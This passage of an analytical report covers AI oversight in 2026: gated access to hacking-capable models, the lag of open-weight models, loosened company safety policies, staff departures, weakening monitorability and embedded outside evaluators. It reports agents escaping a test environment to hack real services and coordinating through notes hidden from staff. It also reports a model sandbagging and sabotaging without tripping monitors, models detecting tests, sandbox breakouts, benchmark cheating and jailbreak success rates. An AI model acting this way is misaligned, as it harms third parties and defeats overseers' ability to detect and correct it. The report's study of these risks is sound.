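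By mid-July the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak also needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to a CNBC report cited in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. CNBC relied on two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place in the "trusted partner" programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

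Anthropic divided access to its November models differently. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Everyone can therefore use the model, and only those who want fewer safeguards need approval. The approved group had grown from a few companies to whole professions in seven months, although it had no members for two weeks in June.

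### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a restriction on a capability effectively ends when somebody releases an open-weight model that is equally capable. In July 2026, AISI estimated how long that takes. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and others to an expert with ten years' experience. For every open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

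AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Breaking into it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The institute gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them.

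Estimates of general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and in May it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It compares that gap, 8 points on the index, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to a closed model from December, a lag of six months. But it agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking.

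Mozilla estimated the 4.4-month lag between open and closed models from data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely as long as they depend partly on distilling the models ahead of them.

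The newest figure does not show that open models are closing the gap in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this may not mean that the gap has grown since July. But AISI had warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

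### Why a benchmark gap may misstate the danger

Two tests of the same model can give very different impressions. In July AISI and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights. One test asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any program on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most successful closed models.

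An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the price of one long run on The Last Ones, a simulated network, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude models. But The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so ten noisy attempts on a well-run company would probably have a lower chance of success.

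Benchmarks also compare what models can do, whereas a criminal cares about what a model will do on request. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the closed American models before testing them, which ordinary customers can't do. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, and more elaborate attacks might succeed where simple ones failed. Whatever the exact figures, a downloaded model that is months behind may be more useful than the best closed one to someone who is not on an approved list. People who download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

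The skill of the person using the model matters too. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a model that anyone could buy and built its own software around it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, so it probably understated their capabilities slightly. New techniques could also improve models that people have already downloaded.

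Test scores can also overstate what a model can do if they count answers reached by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reached some of its correct answers this way when the security firm Irregular tested it. People who are allowed to download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. TechInformed gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, those take up 1,400 gigabytes, about as much memory as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips have. That requirement would stop a teenager with a laptop but not a criminal group that can rent a server.

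### The adaptation buffer, with Mythos as an example

Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner compares permanent restriction to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

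She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before the first model has it. Much of the preparation needs no AI. For example, governments can train the operators of power grids and water systems and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack.

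On 7 April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which can write complex exploits without human help. The time it takes open-weight models to match that ability can now be measured. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the general lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, so a defender that spring could have expected a downloadable equivalent between 7 August and 7 December.

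| Event | Date | Days since 7 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI reports that a second closed model has matched Mythos Preview | 30 April | 23 |
| Anthropic puts a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Earliest expected date of a downloadable equivalent | 7 August | 122 |
| GLM-5.3's weights due | 28 August | 143 |
| Latest expected date | 7 December | 244 |

GLM-5.3 arrived near the early end of that range. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it was so good at exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai was therefore a keeper itself for two of the buffer's twenty weeks. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos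 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. If Anthropic's test of the safeguards is right, the delay did more good than they did.

Whether GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Anthropic found that it came close at writing exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). But if Epoch's lag of six to seven months is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model would only match the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The buffer may therefore have lasted longer than twenty weeks for the most difficult attacks.

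The partners in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users stay exposed to a flaw until the software's maker repairs it and they install the repair. If the maker takes 90 days, a common industry deadline, and users take another 30, that leaves 23 of the 143 days for the search. If a partner found a flaw after the end of April, users would still be exposed to it when GLM-5.3's weights were due. Urgent repairs are faster, but many old machines never receive them.

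Security fixes can even help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Each fix reveals where the flaw is, so attackers with a capable model leave defenders less time to distribute the fix. The adaptation buffer for Mythos may have been long enough to find many flaws but too short to change how software makers deliver updates. Toner acknowledges that a buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together.

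### Useful delay or power over access

Supporters of restricted release can point to those 10,000 flaws. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" and thinks defenders should use it. On this view, even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile. A delay of a few months is roughly what one would expect from RAND's model of falling costs.

Critics mostly accept that some delay is reasonable, but question who decides and by what rules. RUSI acknowledges good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public, but objects that nobody outside government can see the threshold that brings a model under American review. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under a published law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the June restrictions as "No law. No process. No oversight."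 OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers approved for GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders could not tell whether those customers ran the systems most in need of protection or simply had good connections in Washington.

Those who control the list of trusted partners have reasons to misuse it, because that control is valuable. RUSI thinks a place on the list may be worth a lot commercially, and that a developer negotiating alone with the government is in a weak position to refuse its requests. Leicht points to a conflict inside the government. An intelligence agency with first access to a new model learns which flaws the model can find, and may prefer to exploit them before the owners of the affected systems can fix them. Officials could also trade access for concessions in unrelated disputes with allies. Leicht considers such restrictions harmful but expects them, partly because frontier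 models take so much computing power to run that developers could not serve everyone.

David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington with talk of a cyber weapon, though he conceded that "there was some truth to it". AISI's tests found a real jump in ability, which is evidence against some people's view that the restricted launch of Mythos was a publicity stunt. The tests do not show that Anthropic chose the right partners.

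The events of 2026 support a short delay in release more than they support government control through an unpublished list. Glasswing gave defenders a head start by letting its partners use the model for nine weeks before ordinary customers could buy anything comparable. The order of 12 June may have kept attackers from exploiting a jailbreak, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, when they had only about eleven weeks left before GLM-5.3's weights were due. It also showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a model overnight. RUSI expects such customers to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one. If so, a restriction meant to limit who has a capability would increase demand for open-weight models, which make that capability more widely available.

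American keepers also have little control over when the buffer ends. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Z.ai decided when to release GLM-5.3. According to Mozilla, Washington has debated banning open-weight models and decided against it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues against a ban because it would lead users worldwide to download Chinese models, and says American laboratories should instead develop open models whose dangerous abilities are hard to restore. Researchers have not yet shown that they can reliably build such models. Even if they do, attackers could still use GLM-5.3, because anyone with a copy can keep it indefinitely.

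## AI companies as guardians of their own models

Restricting who may use a model achieves little if the company that built it lowers its own standards or cannot tell what the model is doing. Outsiders can look for signs of either problem in the companies' written promises, in which employees leave and why, and in how well staff can monitor each new model.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised to stop developing and releasing models if it could not get those safeguards ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York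 and the European Union built on these frameworks.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic on pausing | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | No promise to stop |
| Anthropic on theft of its models by foreign states | Strong security required at a higher capability level | Strong security recommended for the whole industry |
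| Anthropic on models that automate AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No promised case, and a threshold at which AI progress doubles its 2018–24 pace |
| Anthropic on disclosure | Reports on individual models | Also reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| OpenAI on release | Nothing above "medium" risk | Would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had released a similar one |

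Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it could not determine from its tests when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave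 Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic relaxed its promises about future models while saying that it could no longer show the danger was small. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, had reassuring experiments to cite when it relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not help, but it still lowered its standard without evidence that the risk had fallen.

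Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change. They argue that if Anthropic admits to high risk in a report and justifies going ahead, it will attract much less scrutiny than it would have by breaking a public promise to pause. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund still came to see the change more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

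People still disagree about how firm that promise was. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the exception had grown well before the promise disappeared. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as one that lapsed whenever other companies failed to delay. Many people evidently shared the commenter's reading, and Anthropic did not correct them.

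The text also changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense in a new field, but it makes it harder to hold a company to its commitments. The February version removed references to hacking, which Anthropic had been assessing without making it a formal category. Six weeks later, the company restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking.

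### OpenAI's pause

Some experts praised OpenAI for publishing its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. But one critic objected in a blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to the most dangerous capabilities. The looser framework still helped slow the company down in August 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest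 models it meant to release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some work but were not stopping, and that the whole industry now preferred the milder word "pacing". Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

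The pause was short, and OpenAI alone decided when it could end. But OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing, even though critics had dismissed its promises, so written commitments are an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on training models, not on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, this was because researchers who saw the danger kept working, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

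Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem for superintelligence. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His admission that there is no plan yet is better evidence, because he would know.

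By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleges a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent evaluator, and replied that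 talking to METR was the job. The three also fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence, but either would be worrying. If OpenAI is right, people it trusted with safety work mishandled its secrets, and if the researchers are right, the company punished them over the kind of contact that lets outsiders check its work. Weinberg's plan for a permanent cadre would not have protected the researchers.

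The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. One reason to follow this advice, from Coxon's account, is that careful people who stay may not slow the race at all. But if the most worried employees leave and less worried ones replace them, a company can become less cautious without losing numbers or skills. The earlier turnover model didn't capture this effect because everyone in it was equally likely to leave.

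These departures are serious, but they are anecdotes and don't establish a rate of turnover. Five people left in about a month, one of whom did not work on safety. At the illustrative 15 per cent turnover used earlier, a safety staff of 200 would lose 30 people in an ordinary year, and the news would not report most of those departures. A proper test would need staff numbers, lengths of service and reasons for leaving over several years, both at the companies and at the government institutes that test their models.

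A company can also lose oversight by reorganising people who stay. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle subjects such as biology and hacking. Constantin originally objected that no single team had the whole picture any more, while OpenAI says that all these leaders report to one head of safety. After the Air Force split up its nuclear command in 1992, the consequences took fifteen years to become public, so four months are not enough to judge OpenAI's change.

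### Why each new model tests its overseers

In July 2026, according to Forlini, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, after leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

Government testers had trouble too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which a few agents went outside their task and used the internet access AISI had given them to act against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

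Both organisations now rely heavily on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons through a task before it acts.

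In May 2026 AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts to forecast how overseeing AI systems could get harder. Seven months later Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported the institute's tests of new models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning reveals. No other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

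OpenAI found the same in its own model, Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

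In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) compares the two tendencies to a seesaw. Invented numbers show how they can interact. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and its monitors catch 95 per cent of those cases, so one slips through. The next model misbehaves half as often, but its monitors catch only 80 per cent of cases, so two slip through.

| | Old model | New model |
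| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases of misbehaviour per 10,000 tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Share that monitors catch | 95% | 80% |
| Cases that staff see | 19 | 8 |
| Cases that nobody sees | 1 | 2 |

The company's alerts would fall by more than half while undetected misbehaviour doubled. This matters for interpreting an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Either better behaviour or poorer detection could explain that result.

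Testers therefore need evidence that does not depend on how the model explains itself. OpenAI set traps in very difficult hacking exercises to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. This is better evidence of improvement because anyone can observe an attack on a decoy. But a model may behave better if it suspects a test. AISI found that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

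Each model generation tests the overseers again because methods that worked on one model may fail on the next. Nuclear missile crews could use what their predecessors had learned, since the missiles changed little from year to year. In contrast, OpenAI put Astra on general sale only ten weeks after the first customers got Sol. AI overseers' knowledge of the previous model can therefore become less useful even without staff turnover.

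### Whether people lose skills they hand to AI

AI can also weaken oversight by doing the overseers' work for them. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). People who stop doing a job may become worse at checking it, and some direct evidence on this comes from medicine.

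*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies in four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

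The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill is only one possible explanation. Nobody assigned patients at random, so the mix of patients could have changed. For example, if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have growths, they would find fewer growths in the other patients without becoming less skilled. The review found no other study that directly tested for lost skill.

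A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 tested for a loss of skill and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
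| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after using AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate of 31 per cent lower is outside that range, although the two studies' uncertainty ranges overlap and they measured different things. The experienced Norwegians may have had little reason to rely on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. The inexperienced doctors gained months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

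In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better. They studied only six doctors, so this is weak evidence. Together, the studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but do not establish that it happens, even in colonoscopy.

The comparison is even looser for AI companies, because a doctor can go back to working without AI, but no team could read everything that thousands of agents do. Under OpenAI's new procedures, automated systems inspect the agents' activity and alert staff to the worst cases. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. The skills most at risk are therefore judging alerts quickly and noticing when alerts have stopped even though the problems have not.

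### Three years of evidence

Safeguards have improved on several measures. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers still got past every system's safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

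Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). But Anthropic says that the model often suspects it is being tested, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

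The companies are also spending more on safety and publishing more about it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Both companies have let outside assessors in. But the companies ran most of the favourable tests on their own products. Publishing more also makes a company's problems more visible, as it did with the American nuclear arsenal.

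Whether this amounts to a trend depends on the time scale. The oldest framework is just over three years old, which is about one staff generation. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI have each loosened their promises in one major revision. If a major revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten promises, there would be a one-in-four chance that both companies' revisions loosened them. The two decisions were also not independent, since both companies pointed to what rivals might do. OpenAI is now revising its framework again to add the stronger safeguards from August.

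Models change fast enough for a trend to show much sooner. If monitorability varied only at random, three successive models would each score lower than the last one time in six, but five would do so only one time in 120. An institute that ran the same tests on every new model could therefore establish a decline within a year or two. AISI has tracked these properties only since May, but its findings agree with its forecast and with OpenAI's own tests, so declining monitorability is the best-supported sign of erosion so far. The decline does not mean that the overseers have become careless, since OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in the same summer that its newest model proved harder to monitor.

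## Proposals for oversight of AI that lasts

OpenAI and a British government institute chose to publish their tests, which is the main reason outsiders know that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Most proposals for better oversight would make this kind of knowledge depend less on a company's choice. Some would put outside inspectors in the companies' offices, and others rely on laws, treaties or agreed limits on what anyone may build. A different approach is to assume that control will eventually fail and try to reduce the harm when it does.

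### Inspectors in the companies' offices

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

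Such inspectors can remedy erosion from within only if they work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model also cannot tell whether the company monitors every place it uses the model, or how it responds to a warning.

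METR, a non-profit evaluator, was the first to get this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

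In its first big study at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

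Even this small team found things that outsiders could not have known. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

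The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and Dahl's remedy of informing the public met the same difficulty with nuclear weapons.

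OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it studies | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Anthropic can require redactions, and could decline requests during the autumn study |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine control over themselves or their successors | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
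| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

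Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions of its work. Under one of them, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI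 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

These limits would matter less if the assessors could insist on more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out an unusually clear procedure for seeking it. Transluce's staff can ask for further access and will report publicly what OpenAI refused. They can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. But OpenAI decides what they see, approves the individual staff, and has not settled the details of a second, broader study that both sides intend for early 2027. After a short pilot, a company can drop a critical assessor by not renewing the arrangement. Anthropic has pledged continuing access, which is better, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke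 any authority METR has there.

Assessors depend less on AI companies' money than one might expect. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies supply the computing. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating without a company's goodwill. Other ties are harder to remove. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. An assessor that might later be bought by a company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

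Relying on a few evaluators also makes their judgements less independent of one another. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a partner, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. Evaluators who share a method may all miss the same problem, as the four groups that should have checked the missiles at Minot did.

There may also be too little to audit so far. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop such standards. Cotra seems right about the science, but the lack of standards is a reason to start inspections early and treat them as research.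 Unlike an accountant, who can work from finished accounts, an evaluator who arrives after a training run may have missed the behaviour that mattered.

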